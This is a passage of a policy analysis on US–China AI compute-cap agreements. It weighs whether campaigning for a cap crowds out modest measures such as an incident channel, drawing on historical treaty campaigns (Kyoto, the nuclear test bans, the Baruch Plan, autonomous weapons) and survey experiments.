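Most other countries can neither train frontier models nor stop the United States and China from signing a deal, but some could make the deal fail afterwards. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had become the third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. If a compute cap applied only on American and Chinese soil, companies from both countries would have a reason to build data centers in places like these.

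The same governments could give inspectors badly needed data on chip imports and electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both, The Vanguard USA reported. Sharing a register of these disclosures with a treaty body would help to find clusters too small for satellites to spot. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of its rule. Countries that cooperate willingly would be more useful than those acting under threat, but Trump's tariffs in 2025 alienated much of Southeast Asia.

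These countries mostly want access to chips and the investment that comes with data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers for chip exports, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips as leverage over states that could lean towards either the United States or China. That leverage weakens as China becomes a second supplier. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. A cap on computing power would make a bargain harder still, because the United States and China would be asking other countries to accept a limit before most of them had built anything near it. Those countries would probably want guaranteed computing time or access to models in return.

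The supplier states have more leverage. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make equipment, chips or memory that neither power can fully replace yet, so any of them could weaken an embargo by declining to join it, and a treaty body would struggle to track new chips without their factories' records. They would also bear much of the cost of a cap through lost sales. An American offer to lift controls on China would suit ASML very well, but a lasting limit on how many chips the world may use would not. The supplier governments would accept such a limit only if they were paid to or were persuaded that the danger is serious enough.

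## Whether pursuing one agreement crowds out others

Pursuing an agreement can do harm even if nobody ever signs it, if the effort makes a better agreement less likely or weaker. This effect is called *crowding out*. Someone could accept the whole case for compute limits and still object to pursuing them on this ground. The opposite effect, *crowding in*, occurs when work on one agreement makes another more likely or stronger.

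Nobody seems to have published the full crowding-out argument against compute agreements. The version below is a reconstruction from authors who make parts of it. It has four premises:

1. The effort available for international AI agreements is limited.
2. Compute-focused agreements take a large share of that effort.
3. The same effort would achieve more if it went to other agreements.
4. If people stopped pursuing compute agreements, the effort really would go to the others.

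Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* comes closest to arguing that pursuing one agreement crowds out others. Leicht thinks that calls to pause AI set back AI safety, even by the standards of someone who mainly fears catastrophe, because they reduce political support and will probably produce a bad law. But Leicht writes mostly about the US Congress and doesn't say that a compute treaty would displace a hotline. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns against "setting unrealistically high goals at the start" and treats binding agreements between the two countries as a bonus. Sheehan also admits that this modest approach might not be enough.

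### Where the effort goes

Leaders' time and specialist expertise are certainly limited. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and few people understand both chip engineering and arms control. But the total effort available for AI agreements can grow. The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That alarm led to new diplomatic effort that wasn't diverted from another AI agreement.

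Public concern about one danger may also grow without reducing concern about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about harms such as bias and misinformation. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured worry, so they don't show whether negotiating one agreement would take diplomats' limited time away from others.

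Governments do not put a large share of their effort on AI agreements into limiting compute. None has officially proposed a compute cap to its rivals. The US–China talks planned for November 2026 were to cover warnings about safety problems, ways of testing advanced systems and the misuse of AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The incident channel wasn't operating by then, but talks on a compute cap can't have drawn negotiators away from it, because no such talks took place. Governments do put a lot of work into chips, as the 132-page American rule of November shows, but they do so to keep chips from rivals.

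Crowding out is more plausible among researchers and campaigners. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of open research questions, says that people typically identify compute and security as the main levers for controlling AI development, and that other levers, such as steering leading researchers away from dangerous work, are neglected. But nobody appears to have measured how many researchers or how much money go to compute agreements, and the same people often work on several kinds of agreement, as Ben Harack and Robert Trager do.

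Whether people would achieve more by working on a different agreement depends on their skills. A lawyer who can draft an incident-reporting law could probably do more for the incident channel, which needs such laws, than for a cap on computing power that no government is negotiating. But an engineer who designs network taps would add very little to a hotline. A hotline also needs only a small staff, so it couldn't use everyone who now works on limiting computing power.

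The weakest of the four premises is that the effort would move to other international agreements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risks of misaligned AI and AI takeover. Someone who believes that would be more likely to look for another route to a halt than to switch to drafting notification templates. Leicht's alternative to a pause begins with transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers, followed by independent audits of AI companies. A legislature can do most of this without a foreign partner, so even critics of the pause might not move the effort to other international agreements.

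### How a drive for compute limits could do harm

Two agreements can compete for negotiators' attention. The clearest AI example is the Geneva meeting of May 2024, where the American delegation wanted to discuss runaway AI. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed this as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese delegates had come wanting those controls lifted. Export controls did take time from the discussion of runaway AI, but they are existing American restrictions on China, not a cap on both countries' computing power. The setback was also fairly short, since Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons six months later.

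Separate talks would make a repeat less likely. A Brookings proposal would limit the US–China dialogue to exchanging technical practices, put export controls and any regulatory cooperation on separate tracks, and leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Separate tracks would protect each meeting's agenda, but governments would still have the same number of experts to send.

A drive for strict limits can also use up political capital, the goodwill and votes a politician can draw on for a cause. Leicht's example is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. Within hours, moderate Democrats called it "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expects other lawmakers to condemn the moratorium too, because doing so is an easy way to show that their own AI proposals aren't hostile to growth. They may well do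 so, but that would help their proposals. Leicht doesn't identify a modest measure that lost votes because of the moratorium. An incident channel needs no vote in Congress, while a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so the two would compete for votes only if the channel depended on a new reporting law.

Distrust over a contested demand might spread to an easy one. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". If so, an American request for a compute cap might make Chinese officials unwilling to discuss even a hotline.

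Events in September 2026 offer a rough test of whether pursuing one agreement crowds out others. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. The Global Times described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Two weeks later, the US and Chinese governments announced the incident channel and a dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The state-run China Daily accused Amodei and his allies of trying "to blunt China's AI advance" but welcomed the planned dialogue in the same article, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

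So the dispute over pacing didn't stop the easy step. This is a weak test, though, because Amodei runs a company, and Beijing might find the same demand harder to set aside if it came from the American president. But dropping the demand might not earn much trust. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts told the Global Times that Americans who want to slow down and those who don't are both trying to contain China.

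Distrust has spread more readily to the tools a compute treaty would need. In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, which the regulator said could be tracked and switched off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). A treaty body would use much the same technology to check where chips are. Because American politicians first proposed it as a way to enforce controls against China, Chinese officials have a reason to reject it even in an agreement that binds both sides.

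The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar but broader complaint, that competition between the United States and China, including American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies, has held back an international framework for AI safety. This is a reason against agreements among allies to deny chips to China, but a much weaker one against a mutual cap, which would also limit the United States.

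Finally, a weak or early agreement can reduce the pressure for a better one. Leaders who signed a limit too high to restrain any developer could still tell voters that they had dealt with AI. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) see similar "misplaced reassurance" in American export policy. No compute threshold would cover either of their two examples, which are the small models that Ukraine's armed forces run on modest hardware, with millions rather than billions of parameters, and Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

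Gupta and Reddie write about chip exports and weapons, but a treaty against uncontrollable AI would have a different purpose. Some supporters of such a treaty say it shouldn't cover everything. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues for controls on superintelligence, suggests dealing with autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare under separate agreements. No one knows whether leaders would still want those agreements after signing a compute treaty, since no government has signed one.

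Leicht describes a more damaging version, in which Congress passes an American moratorium before anyone has negotiated a treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries. The United States would have less influence over the industry when treaty talks began, so the moratorium would crowd out the treaty it was meant to prepare for.

### How one agreement can help another

Work on compute limits can also help other agreements. Belfield shows how compute governance could help implement four arrangements, from domestic regulation to an international agency. Scher and Thiergart chose to study how to locate AI chips partly because many other goals, such as monitoring how governments and companies use AI, may require it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that several international proposals, including a conditional safety treaty and a chip agreement, depend on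 the same missing technology: meters inside chips, proof that a training run followed the rules, enforcement built into hardware, and checks that don't expose secrets. One successful research programme would help all of these proposals, but it would do nothing for an agreement on DNA screening and little for a hotline, so the benefit goes mostly to other strict agreements.

An easy agreement can also help a strict one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. The pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier sooner each month, leaving the other less time to respond, so the monitoring has to improve. In Gan's illustrative example,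 cooperation holds until month 18.9. Matched safety research that each side can verify extends it to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the example shows how joint research, which the two governments could begin without any cap, might make a later cap last longer.

People who get to know each other while discussing a demanding proposal can also use those contacts for a modest one. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in February 2025 as a network of existing organisations, and its main job is to represent China abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to experts who already had strong connections with foreign colleagues and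 with their own government, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Yao had also joined the scientists who drafted strict red lines in Beijing in 2024. But few people have such contacts, which is also why their attention is scarce.

A bold demand can also make a modest one look acceptable, which political scientists call the *radical flank effect*. Leicht argues that it fails for the data centre moratorium because it requires moderates who share the radicals' goal but want gentler means, and moderate Democrats rejected the goal itself. The conditions look somewhat better internationally, since the officials who negotiated the incident channel share a fear of AI accidents with people who want a cap. Trump agreed to the channel less than two weeks after calling the push to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy". Perhaps the channel was a comfortable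 way to show concern without slowing anything. But the two governments had been discussing AI talks since the spring, so they might have agreed to it anyway.

### The example with side effects

In the invented example used earlier, a year's work on a compute cap gains 1.2 and the same work on a notification channel gains 0.8. That comparison assumed that neither affects the other. Now let $d$ be the change in the channel's chance that the drive for a cap causes. The channel is worth 5 if the parties keep it, with compliance of 0.8, so the net gain from working on the cap is

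$$G_{\text{net}} = 1.2 + d \times 5 \times 0.8 = 1.2 + 4d$$

| Effect on the channel's chance | Net gain from work on the cap | Compared with 0.8 from work on the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 5 points | 1.4 | Cap leads |
| No change | 1.2 | Cap leads |
| Falls by 10 points | 0.8 | Equal |
| Falls by 15 points | 0.6 | Channel leads |
| Falls by 30 points | 0 | Work on the cap achieves nothing overall |

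A fall of 15 percentage points, from 40 to 25 per cent, reverses the ranking. That would be a large effect for a campaign to have on a separate negotiation, and there was no sign of one in the events of September 2026. Both governments have now agreed to the real channel, so the damage would be to how well it works. Lowering compliance by 0.12 would produce the same loss of 0.6.

Even when the channel leads, giving up on the cap isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose the drive for the cap cuts the channel's chance by 15 points, leaving a net gain of 0.6. If the cap's supporters stop and a share $s$ of their effort moves to the channel, the world gains roughly $0.8s$ instead. This is better only if more than three-quarters of the effort moves, which seems unlikely for people who think a halt is the only acceptable answer. Without the side effect, the drive for the cap gains 1.2, which is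 more than the roughly 0.8 gained by moving all of the effort to the channel.

### Telling crowding out from a common cause

If the cap and the incident channel both fail, the same obstacle may have stopped both, so the push for the cap may not be to blame. Before the September summit, senior American officials doubted that any AI agreement with China could be enforced or verified, and Trump's team disagreed over whether to negotiate at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Either problem would obstruct both a cap and an incident channel.

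The two explanations predict different things.

| What to observe | If the cap crowds out the easy agreement | If both fail for the same reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Easy talks stall when calls for a cap grow, and recover when they fade | Both advance after a scare and stall when relations worsen | Calls for pacing and official talks both grew during 2026 |
| Other negotiations | Talks stall only where someone is demanding a cap | Talks stall even where nobody is | Western governments turned away from AI risk in 2025 without facing such a demand |
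| Staff | Officials leave the easy talks to work on the cap | Few officials work on either | No official talks on a cap |
| Sticking points | Objections to the easy agreement mention the cap | Objections concern other matters | The channel lacks reporting rules, thresholds and staff |

The two governments were supposed to hold at least one AI dialogue meeting before the September summit, but by 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay, this looked very unlikely. The Los Angeles Times describes slow progress since the spring, long before the essay, so the timing alone doesn't show that the essay crowded out the meeting.

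The Western retreat in 2025 is better evidence. Lawfare attributes it chiefly to the Trump administration's influence, along with geopolitical competition, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success, and does not list a campaign for compute limits among the causes. As for the channel's sticking points, the China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments first need domestic systems that make companies report serious incidents. Abandoning the idea of a cap wouldn't create those systems.

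The evidence favours a common cause, but it comes from a period in which no government was seriously pursuing a cap on computing power. If a government did pursue one, the best evidence would be records of how it assigned its negotiators and why the other side refused particular texts. Public statements would be less reliable, because a government that never wanted a hotline could blame the cap for its refusal.

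### When easy agreements displace strict ones

Pursuing a modest agreement might also crowd out a stronger one. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes explorers in a collapsing cave. Some want to leave, while moderates suggest going on with helmets. When a large rock falls, the group might have turned back, but the moderates use the moment to persuade the reckless members to put on helmets. Similarly, a serious AI accident might make leaders briefly willing to limit training, but agreeing to a hotline would let them show that they had acted without limiting it.

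In the example, a much smaller side effect would matter. Raising the cap's chance by one percentage point is worth $0.01 \times 100 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, as much as raising the channel's by 15 points. If work on the channel lowered the cap's chance by 1.3 points, the loss would cancel the channel's whole gain of 0.8. If it raised the cap's chance by 0.7 points, the channel would become the better choice. Nobody could measure changes this small, so anyone who thinks a cap is very valuable has to judge the direction of the effect without much data.

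Opponents of limits expect easy agreements to lead to strict ones. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which supports talks but advises against signing anything, warns that the talks could "drift toward enforceable limits on AI". If hotlines reliably satisfied the demand for action, opponents would have less reason to worry about them. But their worry doesn't show that easy agreements do lead to strict ones.

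Whether an easy agreement helps or hinders a harder one probably depends on what it gives later negotiators to use. A declaration that creates no duties gives them nothing, though leaders still get credit for it. A channel for sharing incident reports, backed by reporting laws, would produce a record of what AI systems had done, which could strengthen the case for a limit on computing power or show that one was unnecessary. Joint research on verification would make such a limit easier to accept, unless governments cited the unfinished research as a reason to postpone the decision.

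## What earlier treaty campaigns show about crowding out

No government has yet seriously pursued a cap on computing power, so the best evidence about crowding out comes from earlier treaty campaigns. In each of the four below, governments or campaigners sought a demanding agreement while a more modest one was available.

| Campaign | Demanding agreement | More modest alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
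| Climate, from 1992 | Binding emission targets for developed countries | Adaptation, energy research, deals on single gases | A weak treaty, with other measures alongside it |
| Nuclear testing, from 1958 | Ban on all tests | Ban on all but underground tests | Modest ban in 1963; full ban agreed in 1996 but not in force |
| Atomic energy, 1945–46 | International ownership of dangerous nuclear activities | Sharing science first, then inspections | Neither |
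| Autonomous weapons, from 2014 | Binding treaty | Voluntary rules for military AI | Voluntary rules, but no treaty by the end of 2025 |

### The Kyoto Protocol

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–12. The United States never ratified it, and China and India had no targets.

Ten years later, in *The Wrong Trousers*, Prins and Rayner made probably the best-known accusation that a treaty had crowded out other efforts. They argued that Kyoto had become the "sole focus" of climate policy and had wasted the fifteen years since the Rio Earth Summit of 1992. Kyoto's supporters treated doubts about the treaty as doubts about climate change, which made it politically difficult to admit its faults, and they made it taboo to discuss adaptation, meaning preparation for the effects of a warmer climate.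 Perhaps the worst effect, in Prins and Rayner's view, was that Kyoto gave worried voters the impression that governments were acting, which reduced the pressure on governments to do more.

Prins and Rayner wanted a mix of policies, including far more public spending on energy research and adaptation. They also objected to seeking consensus among 168 countries when as few as ten political units, counting Europe as one, would largely determine future emissions.

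Prins and Rayner's evidence for the taboo is weaker than it looks. They quote Al Gore calling adaptation "a kind of laziness", but that comes from a 1992 book, five years before Kyoto, so the hostility to adaptation can't have started with the treaty. More likely, both the hostility and the treaty came from a belief that cutting emissions was the only responsible policy. Prins and Rayner also report that an American programme to capture methane, launched before Kyoto took effect, may have cut emissions by more than Kyoto did. So at least one modest measure survived, but in a country that had rejected Kyoto. Crowding out could still have happened among the treaty's supporters.

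*The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a 2010 discussion paper by the political scientists Keohane and Victor, makes the charge more cautiously. It warns that seeking one comprehensive system "may even divert attention" from more practical efforts. Keohane and Victor preferred to improve what they called a *regime complex*, a loosely linked set of separate agreements and institutions. But that set grew during the same two decades in which governments were trying to negotiate a comprehensive system, so the larger effort evidently left room for smaller ones. They mainly attribute the lack of a single system to governments' interests differing too much, which would have been true whatever campaigners asked for.

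They also doubted that the alternative was good enough. In the 2010 paper, they rated the existing regime complex low on all six criteria, including effectiveness and accountability. In the journal version, Keohane and Victor (2011) saw little reason to expect the complex to cut emissions fast enough to keep warming below two degrees. So if Kyoto did displace other measures, the loss may have been fairly small.

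The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments banned them. CFCs also trap heat. According to research that Prins and Rayner cite, the Montreal Protocol may have slowed warming more than the Kyoto Protocol would have with full compliance.

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but trap heat. The Kyoto Protocol's targets covered HFCs, but from 2009 several governments proposed phasing them down through the Montreal Protocol instead. India, China and others resisted for years, arguing in part that HFCs belonged in the climate negotiations. The parties agreed to the phase-down in the Kigali Amendment in October 2016.

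This is the clearest sign of crowding out in the climate case, because reluctant governments could use the broad treaty as an argument against the narrow one. It was probably not their only reason, since replacing HFCs also costs money. Governments reached the narrow agreement ten months after the Paris Agreement, the broad climate treaty that succeeded Kyoto, so the two negotiations made progress together.

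The earlier campaign against CFCs suggests that modest measures can also fail without harming the larger cause. In 1985 the United States, the Scandinavian countries and others tried to ban CFCs in spray cans. They failed, and two years later governments agreed to the much broader Montreal Protocol. A spray-can ban might have been a first step towards the protocol, or it might have delayed the protocol by satisfying the public.

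### The nuclear test bans

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how the talks stalled over underground explosions, which could be mistaken for earthquakes on monitoring instruments. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, but only 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

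The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 visits a year and by 1963 was willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the inspections that would reassure one side reveal too much about the other.

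The United States had proposed a narrower ban, covering tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. Once he changed his mind, the negotiators needed only 12 days, because leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

Pursuing a full ban doesn't seem to have crowded out the limited one. The United States had offered both, and the limited ban was delayed because Khrushchev refused it, not because negotiators lacked time for it. The four-year delay mattered, since the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone. The negotiations over a full ban may even have helped, because they had already brought the two sides' scientists together to study how to detect tests in the atmosphere. The two governments also agreed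 on a hotline in June 1963, while the full ban was still deadlocked.

There is a stronger case that the limited ban delayed the full one. Radioactive fallout, which a later US government study tentatively linked to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, had made testing a public issue. Once testing moved underground, international pressure for a full ban fell, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had also attached conditions to their support for the treaty, including some on nuclear testing. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Figures in the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) imply that 1,518 of the 2,048 tests by 1996 were underground, though some of those were before 1963.

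Governments didn't finish negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests until 1996, 33 years after the limited one. It still isn't in force. According to EBSCO, as of August 2026 it lacked ratifications from nine of the states that must ratify it, including Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

But the full ban had already been deadlocked for almost five years while fallout was frightening people around the world. Public fear had not overcome the dispute about inspections or the armed forces' wish to keep testing, and a few more years of it probably would not have either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that the 1963 treaty committed its parties to work towards a complete ban and laid the groundwork for one. The limited ban probably reduced public support for the full ban, but the obstacles that had stopped the full ban before 1963 explain more of the delay. The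 limited ban was also worth having in itself because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers.

The limited test ban resembles a weak AI compute limit more than it resembles an incident hotline. Like a limit on building large data centres, it restricted only the activity that outsiders could see. It therefore gives more reason to worry that a weak compute limit would displace a strong one than that a compute limit would displace an incident hotline.

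### The Baruch Plan

After the Second World War, the United States considered giving up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the proposals became more demanding.

In November 1945 the science adviser Vannevar Bush suggested a three-stage plan for controlling atomic energy. Countries would first share basic science through a UN agency, then accept inspections and exchange information about their facilities. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage. The US State Department adapted this plan and presented it to the Soviet Union in Moscow that December, and Stalin agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy.

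By March 1946 a group of American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had decided that inspections wouldn't be enough. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with military uses. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN in June. Under his plan, the permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The plan would also begin with a survey of Soviet raw materials, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

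The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, which the United States would not accept. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Bush's first stage, sharing basic science, could be seen as a case of crowding out. It required much less trust than giving an international body the world's uranium, but the later plans made everything depend on that harder step. President Truman had chosen Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, even though Baruch knew little about atomic energy.

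Zaidi and Dafoe also describe how domestic legislation diverted effort from international control. While diplomats were discussing international control, Congress was debating a bill on whether civilians or the armed forces should run the American atomic programme. Scientists who supported international control had to lobby on that bill, which left them less time to examine the international plans. The debate also divided the scientists and probably made international control a more partisan issue. AI researchers who work on both domestic and international rules could face the same problem.

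But the international plans would probably have failed anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes was enough to produce it. Stalin was determined to build a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a defence against the larger Soviet army, and expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have changed the result, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on the two sides. Even Bush's first stage carried risks, because Stalin saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge.

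If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, there was little for Baruch's plan to crowd out. States did create a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 1957. It is unclear whether they could have done so earlier without the quarrel over Baruch's plan.

AI researchers have drawn different lessons from the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that most treat its failure as a warning. One study it reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, much as Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject permanent second place. Another applies the March 1946 idea of international control to AI.

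### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a further human decision. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that are indiscriminate or cause excessive suffering. Many governments and campaign groups want a binding treaty with at least some prohibitions, but the talks work by consensus, so a single state can block it. More modest measures include careful testing, legal review of new weapons and voluntary principles for military AI in general.

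The talks produced 11 non-binding principles in 2019. In February 2023 the United States launched a separate political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states eventually supported. The Netherlands and South Korea held an international summit on the same subject that month.

The demand for a treaty didn't stop governments from acting on their own. The US Defense Department had adopted rules on autonomous weapons in 2012, before the talks began. Pressure for a treaty may also have encouraged the American declaration, since a government that opposes a ban has a reason to offer something milder. But diplomats argued over the definition of an autonomous weapon while other military uses of AI, such as software that analyses intelligence, got much less attention, so a critic could say that the demand for a treaty wasted nine years. Campaigners have the opposite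 worry, that voluntary principles give governments an excuse to avoid a treaty.

A simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty is that armed forces that expect a large advantage from autonomy have a reason to resist a ban, however diplomats organise the talks. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whether states want to limit a weapon depends on how they weigh its military value against its horrors and its effect on stability. Armed forces have less reason to resist voluntary principles, which would explain why only the modest measures succeeded. This evidence doesn't show whether the campaign for a treaty delayed those measures or hastened them.

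### How often treaties work

The case against compute agreements assumes that the same effort would do more good elsewhere. The review *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* helps test that assumption. It found consistent success only among trade and finance treaties. For treaties on other subjects, including security and the environment, enforcement was the only feature drafters could change that might improve results. The project took ten years and covered 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to the lead researcher's account in Democracy Without Borders.

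Weak enforcement is as much a problem for modest agreements as for a compute cap. An incident channel or a declaration on military AI usually has no enforcement. A cap might have some, since its members could refuse to sell chips to a state that broke the rules, as in Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricts its members' trade with countries outside the treaty in the chemicals it controls. Kyoto had no comparable restriction, and Prins and Rayner doubted that anyone could enforce legal obligations against its member states.

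But adding sanctions to a treaty wouldn't necessarily make it work. Governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case their intentions explain the good results. The evaluations also cover a tiny part of the more than 250,000 existing treaties. Researchers can measure trade or pollution far more easily than a war that a hotline call prevented, so the results are a poor guide to the value of crisis channels.

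The study also found that successful treaties worked through social pressure and shared norms rather than slower legal processes. Regular meetings between officials might produce some of that effect without a treaty, which is a point for the modest alternatives. The study doesn't measure what the negotiators would otherwise have achieved, so it can't show whether any treaty displaced a better one.

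### Experiments on mild and strong policies

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested crowding out more directly in six experiments, published in 2019. They asked Americans to imagine they were policymakers. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The mild one was a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Here, electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

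In the first three experiments, some participants could adopt only the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the last three, the researchers varied which policy participants considered first. The table shows support for the carbon tax.

| Experiment | Participants compared | Tax alone or first | Nudge also available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 70% | 55% |
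| 2, with the tax's costs played down | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 2, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 3, with the energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 3, with a pension nudge instead | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| 4 | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 5, with public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| 6 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The energy nudge lowered support for the tax every time. Three of the seven drops, both in experiment 2 and the one in experiment 6, were not statistically significant, but the combined results show a clear, modest effect. Participants seem to have used the energy nudge as a reason to avoid a costly tax aimed at the same problem. They weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies, because the pension nudge made no difference.

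Considering the milder policy first reduced support for the stronger one, but not the reverse. In experiment 4, 87 per cent supported the nudge after considering the tax first, and 84 per cent did when they considered the nudge first. If agreements between states worked the same way, an incident channel might weaken support for a compute cap, but a campaign for a cap wouldn't weaken support for the channel. Critics of compute agreements usually claim the opposite, that pursuing a cap would weaken support for milder agreements.

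Unlike states, these participants each made a hypothetical decision alone, with no rival to persuade or monitor for cheating. A government can want a cap and still refuse one because it expects the other side to break it. The results apply best to the domestic part of treaty-making, where leaders need public support and the US Senate has to approve a treaty. They provide very little evidence about whether China would accept one.

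Expertise may not protect governments from the effect. More than half of the graduates in experiment 5 had worked in jobs that influenced public policy, and the graduates as a group still rated the nudge slightly more effective than the tax. But better information helped in experiment 6. Support for the tax was 72 per cent among participants who were told how little the nudge would achieve, compared with 60 per cent among those who saw the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. A government that announced an incident channel could similarly say that the channel doesn't limit what anyone builds.

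A rough calculation shows how much the effect might matter. In experiment 4, seeing the nudge first cut support for the tax by about 30 per cent, from 61 to 43. Suppose that work on the notification channel in the invented example cut the cap's starting chance in the same proportion, from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent. The loss would be

$$0.006 \times 100 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

The gain from working on the channel would fall from 0.8 to 0.44, so the work would still do more good than harm. But a treaty's chance of success might not fall in proportion to public support. It might not change at all if rival governments are the real obstacle, or it might fall to zero if the treaty needed every vote it could get.

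### How far this evidence applies to AI

Historians can't know whether the limited test ban of 1963 delayed a full ban, because they can't observe what would have happened without it. With fallout and protests continuing, countries might have agreed to a full ban by 1970, or there might only have been more fallout. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch case is effectively a single observation, and that readers should learn from how people made decisions rather than from the result alone. The same applies to the other three cases.

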